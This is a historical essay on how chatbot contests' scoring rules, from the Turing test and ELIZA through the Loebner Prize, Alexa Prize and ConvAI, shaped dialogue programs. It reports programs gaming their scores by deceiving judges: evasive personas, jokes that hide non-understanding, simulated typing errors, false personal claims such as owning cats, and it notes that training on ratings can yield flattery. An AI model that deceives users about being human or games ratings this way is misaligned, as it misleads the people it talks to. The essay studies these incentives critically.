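# How chatbot competitions' scoring rules shaped the behavior of dialogue systems

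## What the contests scored and how a score can change behavior

A chatbot competition is a contest between computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People talk with the programs, usually by typing, and the organizers use their verdicts to rank the programs. The longest-running contest, the Loebner Prize, began in 1991 and rewarded the program that judges found most human. In Amazon's Alexa Prize, customers began rating university teams' programs in 2017 by how much they liked the conversation. Since 2023 the public has voted on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, on websites that show two anonymous replies side by side.

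A contest's scoring rule here means everything that decides who wins: what the organizers ask the judges, how long a conversation lasts, what restrictions apply and how the organizers combine the judges' answers. Passing a program off as human for five minutes is a different problem from getting five stars from someone who knows it is a machine. It is hard to establish how far such differences in scoring shaped the programs, partly because the best-known conversational tricks are older than the contests.

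### Turing's game, ELIZA and PARRY

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator's questions, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. People now use "Turing test" to mean a simpler variant in which a judge has to tell a machine from a human.

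Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Later organizers turned this forecast into a pass mark, though Turing had not set one.

In a less famous passage that matters more for the contests, Turing considered whether a machine's best strategy might not be to answer as a person naturally would. He thought this unlikely to make much difference and declined to go into the theory of the game. Yet the sample answers in the same paper show two ways to play it. The respondent dodges a request for a sonnet by claiming never to have been any good at poetry, and makes a plausible mistake in a sum, taking thirty seconds to give an answer that is off by 100.

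Sixteen years later, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could keep a conversation going while understanding almost none of it. ELIZA scans the user's sentence for keywords from a prepared list, in which some keywords take priority over others. The chosen keyword leads to a template that splits the sentence into parts, and a second rule reassembles some of them, with the pronouns swapped and a stock phrase in front. If a user types "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA answers "What makes you think I hate you". The template looks for "you", then any run of words, then "me". The program discards "It seems that", and it would treat "hate" the same way as "admire" or a string of nonsense. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something the user typed earlier. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports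 how a team found the original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it working on an emulator.

Weizenbaum made ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one side can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. Someone who mentions a long boat ride to a psychiatrist and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. A person who makes the same assumption about ELIZA supplies the understanding that the program lacks.

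PARRY, a program from Stanford University, simulated a paranoid patient and was more complex than ELIZA. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* that it checked each of the interviewer's sentences for signs of hostility or goodwill, raised or lowered three variables labelled fear, anger and mistrust, and then picked a reply from lists of prewritten sentences. If it recognized nothing, it asked what the interviewer wanted, continued the current topic or introduced a new one.

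Eight psychiatrists each interviewed one real patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. The researchers then sent the paired transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer model. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 percent) picked correctly, about what guessing would give. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 of 67 right. With only 41 replies, the psychiatrists' result is also consistent with a true success rate of 60 percent. The test was also easier for PARRY to pass than the 51 percent figure suggests, because the judges who knew about the program could only read transcripts, not ask questions. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) adds that an assistant retyped interviewers' misspelled questions before PARRY received them, and that just three patients supplied the human side. Colby and Hilf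 conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing themselves.

The psychiatrists' comments during the interviews show how playing a paranoid patient helped PARRY. One psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?" and got the reply "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense as an answer. The psychiatrist concluded that the question had not worked very well. A few lines later, the same psychiatrist noticed a non sequitur and suggested that the patient had perhaps become too defensive to answer directly. That reply scored only 2 for paranoia on a scale from 0 to 9, but the patient's overall rating stayed at 9. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (1994) later called the choice of a role in which irrelevant replies look natural "PARRY's finesse".

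By 1972, chatbots were already giving evasive replies and playing roles that excused odd answers. The first Loebner contest came nineteen years later, so the contests did not invent either device. But a scoring rule could determine whether these devices helped a program score well, and whether builders kept using them after better methods became available.

### What the main contests measured

The contests differ most in what they asked people to judge and in what those people knew about their conversation partner.

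| Contest | Years | Who judged | What counted | Did users know they faced a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize | 1991–2019 | Small panels of judges; the public in 2019 | How human each program seemed | They knew that some partners were programs, but not which; in 2019 all were |
| Turing tests with a pass mark | From 2014 | Event judges, later also research participants | Share of verdicts that took the program for a person, against a threshold | They knew that programs were taking part, but not which partner was one |
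| Alexa Prize | 2017–2023 | Alexa customers; a small panel in the finals | Ratings of one to five stars; in the finals also length of conversation | Yes |
| ConvAI | 2017 | Volunteers | Ratings of the conversation | The partner could be a program or another person |
| ConvAI2 | 2018 | Automatic tests, then paid online workers | Fit with human-written replies, then enjoyment | The workers' instructions came from chats between two people |
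| Public-vote leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena | From 2023 | Visitors to a website | Choice between two models' replies | Yes, but not which models |

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) says that Amazon decided against the Turing test format of older contests because it wanted coherent and engaging conversations of up to 20 minutes, and was not interested in whether users could detect the machine. Every program opened by introducing itself as an Alexa Prize "socialbot", the contest's word for a program that makes open-ended conversation with people who know what it is. Entrants therefore gained nothing by hiding that their programs were machines, whereas in the Loebner Prize a program that honestly answered "Are you a computer?" would usually have lost.

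ConvAI2 used two scoring rules. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a first round in which software scored the programs against replies people had written, and a second in which paid workers chatted with the leading entries and reported how much they enjoyed it. The team that won the first round by a wide margin came second in the round judged by people.

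### From a score to a behavior

Nobody can directly measure intelligence or the worth of a conversation, so the organizers of these contests used proxy measures, which are quantities that stand in for what they cared about. These included a judge's guess, a star rating, and the overlap between two strings of words.

A proxy measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for the measure. This is the looser form of Goodhart's law now in common use, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

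Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which this happens, and one of them requires no bad behavior from anybody. Suppose that a program's score M is its true quality G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Choosing the program with the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a program that scores ten points above average will, on average, be only five points better than average. Luck plays a good deal of a part in a contest with ten judges, such as the 1991 Loebner Prize. A score can also fail when programs push it to extremes that nobody had observed when they chose it. Longer conversations may well be better among programs that weren't built to prolong them, but that relation can fail for programs that were.

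Measurement problems get worse when the people being measured have their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In their model, an agent finds another factor that affects the measure, which the organizer had ignored or assumed was constant, and increases it. In a chatbot contest, joking could be such a factor if it makes a program seem human whether or not the program understood the question.

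For chatbots, the pressure of a score can reach a program's behavior by three routes, which often run together.

**Designers write for the score.** A designer reads the rules, or watches judges at work, and adds whatever seems likely to win. Here the score changes the system through the designer's intentions, which requires no data and can happen before the first contest.

**Winners are models for the next year's entrants.** Entrants can copy a winning program without understanding why it won. Shieber illustrated the danger with an imaginary annual prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so it makes sense for everyone else to build bigger springs. Some contests deliberately made copying easier. ConvAI2 supplied working baseline programs and required the winners to publish their training code, which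 is good scientific practice but also quickly spreads whatever the scoring rule favored.

**A program can be trained on the score.** Software adjusts the program's internal settings, or how it chooses among candidate replies, to raise the predicted rating. Training can lead a program to flatter users or change the subject even if no designer thought of it, provided that the program can produce such replies and that they raise the predicted rating. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon gave teams data for this training by sending them users' ratings and comments every day. In the early phase, it also sent more users to the socialbots with higher ratings, which gave those teams more data for improving their scores. Teams could also use the ratings and comments to rewrite their programs by hand.

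### Evidence that a rule caused a behavior

A scoring rule caused a behavior only if the behavior raises the score and the program behaves that way because of this gain. A builder can add a trick that fails to raise the score, or one that raises it by accident. Four kinds of evidence, with different strengths, bear on these two conditions.

*Designers' own statements* are the most direct evidence of their motives. A builder may explain that a program jokes because judges take joking for a human trait, but this doesn't show whether the jokes worked, and winners who explain themselves afterwards may give a neater account than the facts support. Outsiders' opinions are weaker evidence. The University of Rochester's *Meaning, Significance and Methods of Natural Language Processing (NLP)*, a set of course notes, blames the Loebner Prize's conditions for encouraging simple pattern-and-response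 programs in the style of ELIZA. That may be right, but such programs were also easy to write, and in the 1990s no alternative could sustain an open conversation, so entrants might have submitted them under almost any rule.

*Behavior that changes when a rule changes* gets closer to an answer. The same course notes propose disqualifying programs that persist in "jocular blather" or keep pursuing their own topics, and predict that this would transform the entries. An organizer could test this prediction by adopting the proposal. But contests seldom change one thing at a time. Between 2017 and 2018, the ConvAI organizers changed the task and the evaluation and began to supply training data, just as a new type of neural network, the transformer, was becoming dominant in the field. Programs from the two years differ a great deal, but only some unknown part of the difference is due to the scoring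 rule.

*Correlations in logs* come from records of real conversations, of which the Alexa Prize produced more than 40,000 hours in 2017. Amazon assigned users to socialbots at random and without naming the socialbot, so a higher average rating during the semifinals does not mean that one team attracted friendlier users. But random assignment does not control what users talk about once a conversation starts. If people who talk about films give higher ratings, the topic may please them, or cheerful people may prefer to talk about films. Such a correlation can show which behaviors accompanied good scores, and designers may have acted on it, but it cannot establish that those behaviors caused the scores.

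Controlled comparisons can show whether a behavior raises a program's score. Researchers change a single feature of the program, assign users at random to the two versions and compare the scores. The PARRY experiment was careful but lacked this step. Both versions of the program that the Stanford group built were paranoid, and neither had a role that called for straight answers, so the result can't show how much was due to the quality of the simulation and how much to the evasive answers that the role excused. To test whether the score also produces the behavior, researchers can train copies of one model on different scores and compare how the copies behave. This became practical only once training on human ratings was routine, so for the older contests the evidence has to come from what builders said and what happened when the rules changed.

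## The first Loebner contests, 1991 to 1994

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, wanted someone to actually hold a Turing test, and he pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass one. Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, formed a committee to work out how to run the test. Its members included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA. According to Shieber, who served as a referee at the first event, Loebner required only that the contest take place every year and award a prize each time.

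### Rules that protected the programs

The committee took almost two years to plan the contest. *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009) includes Epstein's own account of the planning, which explains why the committee dropped Turing's arrangement of one machine against one person. Every program would have needed a human opponent of equal skill, since otherwise a program might do well only because its opponent was dull. The committee decided instead that each judge would talk with all the programs and several confederates, the contest's word for the humans who converse with the judges.

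Most of the committee thought that any program would lose badly in an open conversation, perhaps for decades to come, so the committee gave each terminal a single posted topic and told the judges to keep to it. Entrants chose their own topics, but these had to be ordinary ones, because exhaustive knowledge of a subject like moon rocks would reveal that the judge was talking to a program. The judges also had to talk as they would with any other person, without "trickery or guile". In a meeting with the referees, somebody suggested imagining a stranger in the next seat on an airplane. You might ask the stranger whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket. Shieber points out that Dennett, who chaired the committee, had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to overestimate programs drastically.

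Each judge ranked all the terminals from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The line did not affect the prize. Accounts differ on how the organizers combined the rankings. Shieber wrote that the highest average rank won. Epstein wrote that the highest median rank won, and quoted his May 1991 memo recommending this method to the committee. Hutchens, who entered a later contest, also gives the median in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997). The memo settles the question in favor of the median, and Shieber probably used "average" loosely.

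Scoring by the median affects which programs do well. Suppose ranks run from 1 for the least human terminal to 8 for the most human. Six judges rank program A at 6, while the other four find it absurd and rank it at 1. All ten judges rank program B at 5. B has the higher mean, 5 against 4, but A wins because it has the higher median, 6 against 5. Under this rule, very low ranks from four of the ten judges don't hurt a program if the other six rank it highly.

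### November 8, 1991

The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston. The organizers found the judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than an ability to type. Seibel, who bought the transcripts of all eighty conversations and interviewed one of the judges, reports in *Turing Test, Etc* (1992) that forty people replied. At the selection interview, each of them typed to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires running to anything. More than half said they had been talking to a human. The ten judges came from this group.

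Six programs took part. The museum had advertised more than 130 requests for application forms, but Epstein told the magazine Discover (1992) that the contest had received "not many more" entries than it accepted. Four confederates were supposed to join the programs, but after almost two hours trying to connect the rented computers, the committee gave up on two of the confederates and started with eight terminals.

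The delay also shortened the conversations. Shieber says each one shrank from about 15 minutes to about seven, but Epstein says the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes. The contest's timestamps fit Epstein's figure better. The excerpts the two published run from 1:11 to 2:55, or 104 minutes, while eight seven-minute conversations would have taken 56. Unless the changeovers lasted almost as long as the conversations, the judges had more than seven minutes at each terminal.

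The two humans, Lisette Gozo and Cynthia Clay, came first and second. Gozo talked about women's clothing and Clay about Shakespeare. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", came third and won $1,500. Five of the ten judges took it for a human. Kenneth Colby, the creator of PARRY, and Peter Colby entered a program on troubled relationships, which two judges took for a human. One judge made the same mistake about a program that played a second-grader.

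Three judges mistook Clay for a machine, one because no human, the judge thought, would know so much about Shakespeare. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) counts only two, but Epstein and Shieber both give three. Clay often quoted long passages from memory, and her messages appeared on the screen all at once, which may have looked mechanical.

Newspapers emphasized that five of the ten judges took Weintraub's program for a human, but part of that number came from how the event was run. The judges knew that at least two terminals had people behind them. After the equipment failed, exactly two did, so a judge who mistook one of the humans for a program had to count a program as human to reach two. Epstein replied that this could explain only two of the errors. Only five of the 77 spectators who handed in forms thought the program was human, which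 gives more reason to doubt the judges' result. Unlike the judges, the spectators could watch all the screens and talk to one another, but they still gave the program the rank that won it the prize, third place directly behind the two humans.

### Why nonsense won

Weintraub had written most of the program well before the contest. *PC Therapist III*, a product description, says that he bought a copy of ELIZA, got bored with it after ten minutes and wrote a replacement in 1986, which he sold for $29.95. The program parses the user's sentence, then either reuses part of it or looks up a related quotation in a large store of jokes and sayings. It also saves most of what users type and can bring it up later. For the contest, Weintraub entered a modified version and had to declare a topic.

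The conversation with Judge 10, part of which Shieber printed, shows how this worked. The judge mentioned the unpleasant weather, claimed to be ready for some fun and asked for a joke that could lift the clouds. The program replied with a stock line, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it", probably triggered by the word "weather" or "clouds". It then repeated the judge's remark about being ready for fun with the pronouns swapped and "Why do you need to tell me" in front, as ELIZA would have done, and ended the message with a long groan. The judge protested that the terminal was trying to make things difficult, "aren't you?" The program mishandled this tag question and produced a question ending in "for you aren't i?", along with a pun on Descartes. Judge 10 later ranked the program above both humans.

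Judge 6, who was not among the five who took the program for a person, saw an even plainer failure. When the judge compared the whimsy of a poet with the whimsy of everyone else, the program returned the sentence almost word for word. The judge asked whether it was repeating things "just for laughs". The next message apologized for the repetition and blamed a missing electronic organizer. Even this judge had offered the program an excuse, one suggested by the topic posted next to the terminal.

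Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic. The program about dry martinis failed at its declared subject when it could not say what gin is made of, whereas irrelevant answers from Weintraub's program counted as whimsy. The persona of a joker excused those answers, much as the persona of a paranoid patient had excused PARRY's. Epstein gave a similar explanation, writing that people put up with irrelevance from jesters, as they do from small children and absentminded professors, so the program "may have won for the wrong reasons".

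The ban on trickery protected Weintraub's joking program from tests that would have exposed it. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether it came back later. The referees had discussed this method the evening before, and it was against the rules. The rules also banned his other idea, asking the same question several times.

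Rose-Ann San Martino, the judge whom Seibel interviewed, said she could recognize the programs because they repeated their answers and didn't answer the questions. The martini program did both, and twice in a row it printed "I REALLY CAN'T SAY. OH WELL." Weintraub's program had thousands of quotations, so it seldom had to repeat a line, and because of its label, it didn't have to answer questions. San Martino felt that it had a personality and was a little sad to learn that it wasn't a person. Under this scoring rule, a joke earned more credit than an admission of ignorance, even though the admission may have been more honest.

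### Simulated typing

The committee argued for months about whether programs should be allowed to imitate a person typing. Weizenbaum considered such imitation trivial and irrelevant. The committee eventually let entrants choose whether to send each message in one burst or letter by letter, with mistakes and corrections.

Weintraub's program made typing errors and corrected them while the judge watched. Epstein thought this imitation of human typing was nearly perfect and listed it first among the reasons for the program's win. Others tried the same trick with less success. Seibel describes a program that made a typing error, went back, and typed the correction ten times faster than any human could.

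Slow typing also gave judges fewer chances to catch a mistake, whether or not Weintraub intended it, because they had to wait for the letters to appear. In the excerpts that Epstein and colleagues print, the martini program gave five replies in 106 seconds, while Weintraub's gave four in 339.

Typing errors are a clear example of behavior that the scoring rule made worthwhile, since they are of no use to anyone who wants information or company from a program. It is less clear that they decided the 1991 contest, because the program that best imitated human typing was also the one that made jokes. In 1993 the organizers removed the advantage of imitating human typing.

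### New topics, the same winner

Some of the committee feared that the previous winner had succeeded because of its topic label, and for 1992 they favored programs with a clear subject. Weintraub entered again, with the topic "men vs. women", and won in a field that had fallen from six programs to three. Shieber thought that Weintraub had changed only the label and kept the same strategy.

The December 1993 contest, in San Diego, is better documented because Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1994) printed long excerpts from it. The newspaper's editor was one of the eight judges, all of whom came from the media. Three programs competed with five humans. Each judge held two conversations at every terminal, the first lasting ten minutes and the second eight. Messages appeared in bursts, so nobody could watch a program typing.

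This time Weintraub's topic was "liberal or conservative". When a judge proposed getting serious and asked whether conservatives care about people, the program replied that a conservative is a liberal who got mugged the night before. The judge called this "very trite" and complained that the program hadn't answered the question. The program still finished first among the three, and Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) reports that it was Weintraub's third win in a row.

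So the program can't have needed the whimsical label or the typing to win, at least against two rivals. In all three contests, it kept its large stock of jokes and its habit of responding to keywords with them. That fits Shieber's view that the finesse lay in the program's manner, not its declared topic. But Weintraub may also have had more and better material than a small field of amateurs. The results can't separate these explanations, because nobody entered a version of the program without the jokes.

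Evasion could make a person seem like a machine. In San Diego, a human participant whose topic was abortion kept switching sides and finally admitted to deceiving the judge out of love for a good argument. Five of the eight judges decided that this participant was a machine.

The program that came second in 1993 is the plainest example of one designed around the contest's rules. Its topic was "bad marriage", and it played a psychoanalyst. When a judge asked how many times it had been married, it answered that "according to the rules" it could not reveal anything personal. Later it said that its task was to help the judge speak freely about bad marriage. Both replies used the contest's restrictions as an excuse to avoid answering.

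Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University took a slower approach. *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (Mauldin, 1994) describes four years of work on a program that practiced on TinyMUDs, text-based online worlds where many people type to one another. There it talked with many people who were not judging it. In San Diego its topic was pets. It claimed to own two cats and said turtles were unsatisfying because they don't seem to have emotions. When asked about snakes, it went back to talking about cats. The cats belonged to its persona, the character that a program presents, and such a false claim is a natural thing to write for a contest that rewards seeming human. The program finished behind both the joker and the psychoanalyst.

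Mauldin's program was called Julia on the TinyMUDs, where players had different needs from judges. *A peek at Julia's implementation* mentions that in "non-Turing mode" Julia let some machine-like behavior show, for example while it was busy saving its map of the world, and calls this reasonable because players might otherwise be surprised. Players who knew the program was busy would know to wait, but a judge could use the same behavior to identify it as a program. The separate mode suggests that Mauldin treated passing for human as something to switch on for a contest, and that ordinary users did not need it.

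Thomas Whalen won in 1994 with a system built to answer questions about a single subject. Hutchens calls it closer to a database than to the other entries, and says it suited the topic restriction perfectly. Whalen refused to use non sequiturs, and blamed this refusal for his finishing behind Weintraub in other contests. His win shows that a program could also succeed under the topic rule by answering questions about its topic.

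### The argument over bigger springs

Shieber told the story of the 1492 flying contest and its ever bigger springs as part of a longer argument about when prizes work. His model of a good prize was the one British industrialist Henry Kremer established in 1959 for human-powered flight around a figure-eight course, which a team won in 1977. Scientists already understood the physics and physiology, so the task lay just beyond what engineers could do, and Kremer's judges paid nothing until someone succeeded. Loebner set a task far out of reach but still awarded a prize every year.

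Shieber thought that restricting the topic did not make the task any more achievable. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees could not agree on whether this was a question about Shakespeare. Clay answered "His brooding" and carried on. A program would have needed to know about New York politics to attempt the topic seriously, but not to make jokes. Shieber saw the same drift among professionals at the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of tests sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Over several rounds, entrants moved from sophisticated language analysis toward keywords and templates.

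The contests up to 1994 support half of Shieber's argument. Weintraub's program, which used methods from the 1960s, won three times, and nothing in the rules gave anyone a reason to attempt something harder. But the argument also predicts that other entrants would turn to similar tricks, and there is little sign that they did. The psychoanalyst, the cat owner and Whalen's question-answering system all conversed differently from Weintraub's joking program. Weintraub had been selling that program for five years before the first contest, so the scoring rule rewarded an existing style rather than creating one. Shieber also complained that the prize diverted effort from research, which is hard to reconcile with his own remark that almost all the entrants were amateurs.

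Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that the annual award gave people time for long-term work, because they could count on a contest and a reward the next year. He added that entrants had to beat only one another, not an ideal program, and that primitive winners would encourage others to try. This answer misses the point of Shieber's story. In that story, an unfinished wing loses to springs every year until it flies, so a guaranteed annual prize supports the people who make springs. Weak winners did not attract more entrants either. Six programs competed in 1991, and three in each of the next two years.

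He also suggested that work on springs might have been useful in its own right. In 1781 Mozart complained that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside, and better suspension would have helped. Any prize could claim such side benefits, so the argument needs examples. Hutchens, who called his own entries "glorious hacks" and expected the contest to fail, provides a modest one. He said that building them had taught him a great deal about how language works.

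Loebner's first and best argument was that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself. People had discussed the test for four decades without noticing how incomplete it was. Epstein's committee found that Turing had never specified a result that could decide a prize, and it had to work out how to combine the verdicts of several judges. The contest also showed that a judge may take expertise as a sign of a machine. Shieber objected that the contest was not a controlled experiment and would add little to what psychologists already knew. The lack of controls limits what anyone can conclude about judges in general, but the committee didn't need a controlled experiment to discover that the test lacked a scoring rule.

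Epstein defended the restrictions by arguing that computers were too inept to fool anyone for long and needed protection in the early years. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who advised the committee, was especially insistent on this. The programs were inept, but that is a weak reason to forbid questions that would expose their flaws. The judges could have picked a winner without this protection, because a judge can rank eight terminals even when every program among them is obviously a machine. Easier conditions might have helped the judges tell weak programs apart, but the audience's rankings suggest they did not help much, since the five programs behind Weintraub's tied. In 1995 the organizers lifted the topic limits and let the judges ask whatever they liked.

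## The Loebner Prize without topic limits, 1995 to 2019

With the topic limits gone, judges could even ask trick questions and type nonsense. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than in previous years. But the organizers had also changed the judges. Everyone on the 1995 panel worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists, and they knew how to expose a program. The results therefore can't show how much of the decline was due to the free questions alone. Joseph Weintraub won anyway, for the fourth time, with his joke-telling program.

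The new rule had a clearer effect on what other entrants built.

### An excuse for knowing very little

Thomas Whalen had won in 1994 with a system that answered questions about a single subject. Once judges were no longer held to a posted topic, he invented a character whose background would excuse its ignorance of most subjects, much as PARRY's persona had excused irrelevant answers. The character was barely literate, so it read no books or newspapers, and it missed prime-time television because it worked nights, cleaning offices at a university. Its boss suspected it of stealing a radio. The program brought this up as early as it could because Whalen hoped curious judges would then ask the questions he had prepared for.

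In one of the 1995 conversations, the program's story helped it only up to a point. The program, as the cleaner, complained of a bad stomach, and the judge asked about "taking pepto", a stomach remedy. The program answered that it had never stolen anything, presumably because it had matched the word "taking". The misunderstanding almost made sense coming from a worker under suspicion. But the program then swore at the judge and had no prepared reply when the judge objected. It gave five replies in a row that amounted to "I don't know" or "What?", until the judge happened to ask where it worked.

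In a report on his defeat, which Hutchens summarizes, Whalen explained that strangers usually talk about a limited number of subjects in a fairly predictable order, but judges who want to expose a program say things nobody would say to a stranger. He wrote that the judges were reluctant to take up subjects his program introduced, and that they had little patience with "I don't know" and were more comfortable with a non sequitur. They agreed that his program had the best-defined personality but gave it no credit for that. Whalen was explaining his own loss and had only his own program's conversations to go on, but within months another entrant had designed a program around his explanation.

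### HeX and the questions that used to be against the rules

Jason Hutchens gave himself one month, February 1996, to build a program that would beat people who had worked on theirs for years. He thought that succeeding would prove something was wrong with the contest. The University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* confirms that his program, HeX, won in 1996. Hutchens described its design before the contest, so he did not make up his reasons after winning.

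He began by collecting the transcripts of all the earlier contests. From these he concluded that word-for-word repetition most often gave programs away, and that long replies seemed more human than curt ones. He also found that judges almost always ended questions with a question mark and usually began them with a word like "what" or "where", which made the questions easy to parse.

HeX put each sentence through a series of steps until one of them produced a reply:

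1. It looked for keywords and for a prewritten reply to them that it had not yet used.
2. It checked for common tricks, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered them with a joke.
3. It generated a sentence with MegaHAL, another of Hutchens's programs, which strings words together according to how often they follow one another in a body of text. HeX used the result only if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
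4. It turned the judge's own words into an evasive reply, using one of hundreds of templates. "What is a glooble?" became "I don't know what a glooble is".
5. It accused the judge of bad grammar or something similar.

Sometimes HeX also added a new subject, always one for which it had replies ready.

The second step was a direct response to the rules. The 1991 rules had forbidden judges to type gibberish. The 1995 rules allowed it, and HeX, the 1996 winner, had a routine for detecting it. HeX still couldn't respond sensibly to gibberish, but it could make a joke instead of revealing that it was a program. Hutchens wrote that he had studied how judges tricked programs and built the routine to deal with those tricks. This is about the strongest evidence in the Loebner record that a rule caused a technique.

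The rules also led entrants to simulate typing. In the 1993 contest, each message appeared all at once, but in 1996 the judges could again watch the letters appear. Hutchens considered this a violation of Turing's idea, and wrote that he "unfortunately" had to imitate typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors to have any chance. Robby Garner, who entered programs from the 1990s onward, took the same view in a discussion under *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019). He praised the organizer of the 2003 contest for accepting whole messages, and called fake typing an obstacle to scientific progress.

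Loebner also began requiring programs to handle sound and pictures as well as text to win the $100,000 grand prize, but this rule had no such effect. Hutchens thought it was so far beyond the technology of the time that it removed the main incentive to enter. He built nothing to meet the requirement and competed for the annual prize instead.

### More subjects, more minutes

When judges can ask about any topic, a program benefits from having replies on as many as possible. Richard Wallace's A.L.I.C.E. won three times in the early 2000s with a huge stock of replies. In *Suzette, the Most Human Computer*, Wilcox and Wilcox (2011) count 41,000 rules in A.L.I.C.E.'s 2005 version, each linking a pattern of words to a reply. Only 55 of them belonged to a topic. If a user claimed to be an accountant, the program went through a list of questions about accountancy, whatever the user answered. Wallace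 defended this design by arguing that in most casual chat, a reply depends only on the last thing the other person said.

Bruce and Sue Wilcox were building a rival system, so they had reason to emphasize these faults. But their description suggests why the program suited the contest. Forgetting what came before does a program little harm when the judge keeps changing the subject, but it does more harm in a long conversation, where the judge can return to an earlier point or notice that the same question always gets the same answer.

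The length of the conversations varied a great deal. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reported conversations of about 15 minutes at that year's contest. The judges ranked six programs and four people from most to least human, and also rated them for "responsiveness" and "human quality". Later contests cut the conversations to five minutes. Wilcox and Wilcox report 10 minutes for 2009 and 25 for 2010.

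There are too few results to show whether short rounds helped programs fool judges, though it would make sense if they did. In 2008, the last year of five-minute rounds, the winner, Elbot, fooled three of twelve judges. In 2010, the winner, the Wilcoxes' Suzette, fooled one of four, the same proportion. There is also little sign that entrants redesigned their programs for longer rounds. Suzette did have features that are useful in a long conversation. It would not repeat anything it had said in the last 20 exchanges, and it usually discarded a line after using it once. But the Wilcoxes had started work on Suzette in 2008 and had intended the technology for a virtual world called Blue Mars, where chatbots would stand in for users who were offline.

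### Suzette and the confusing human

By 2010 the organizers had also stopped asking judges to rank all the terminals together. Each judge now typed into two unlabeled windows, one connected to a program and the other to a person, and had to decide which was which. A program could win either by being convincing or by being paired with an unconvincing person.

Bruce Wilcox described the 2010 final soon afterwards in *Chatbot Suzette Fools One Judge During Loebner Prize Contest* (2010) and, at greater length, under the username skwilcox in *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge*. All four judges came from engineering and computer science at the host university, and students from the same departments played the humans. In the first round, a bug made Suzette repeat whatever the judge typed. The second round went well and the fourth was mixed.

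In the third round, the judge asked whom Suzette would vote for in the coming election, meaning the one for governor of California. Suzette had no useful answer and tried to deflect the question, but the judge repeated it until almost the end of the 25 minutes. Suzette's replies became irritated, then angry, then bored, and it threatened to hang up. Wilcox assumed that the contest was lost, and on points Suzette only tied for second and third place with a program called Cleverbot. But the person in the other window had been vague and confusing, and the judge decided that Suzette was the human. No other program had fooled a judge. Under the rules, fooling one judge outranked the combined scores of all four, so Suzette won over the program that was ahead on points.

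Suzette's temper came from what the Wilcoxes called an emotion chip. The program came to "like" a user who agreed, gave compliments, wrote long sentences or stayed on the subject. It came to "dislike" a user who was insulting, wrote short sentences, changed the subject or refused to answer, and its replies could become paranoid and then hostile. A separate function detected when the user repeated something, which let Suzette respond in a humanlike way. The 1991 rules had also banned judges from asking the same question several times, but they could now do so.

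The Wilcoxes developed this response to deal with abusive users, not to win the contest. They had read Suzette's logs and found that men kept making sexual and abusive remarks to it, so they wrote replies that rebuked these users and later let the program end the conversation. They developed the emotion chip from that work in spring 2009, and the contest later rewarded it.

It is also uncertain how much the anger contributed to the win. In 2010 Wilcox emphasized the odd human partner and wrote that the judge had perhaps "confused himself". The 2011 article calls the emotion chip critical and credits the judge's verdict to Suzette's emotional responses. *Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) repeats this explanation, and neither of the later accounts mentions the human partner. Both causes may have contributed, since an angry program can look more human beside a person who makes little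 sense. Separating them would have required the same judge to compare Suzette with a clearer human, or a calmer version of Suzette with the same human.

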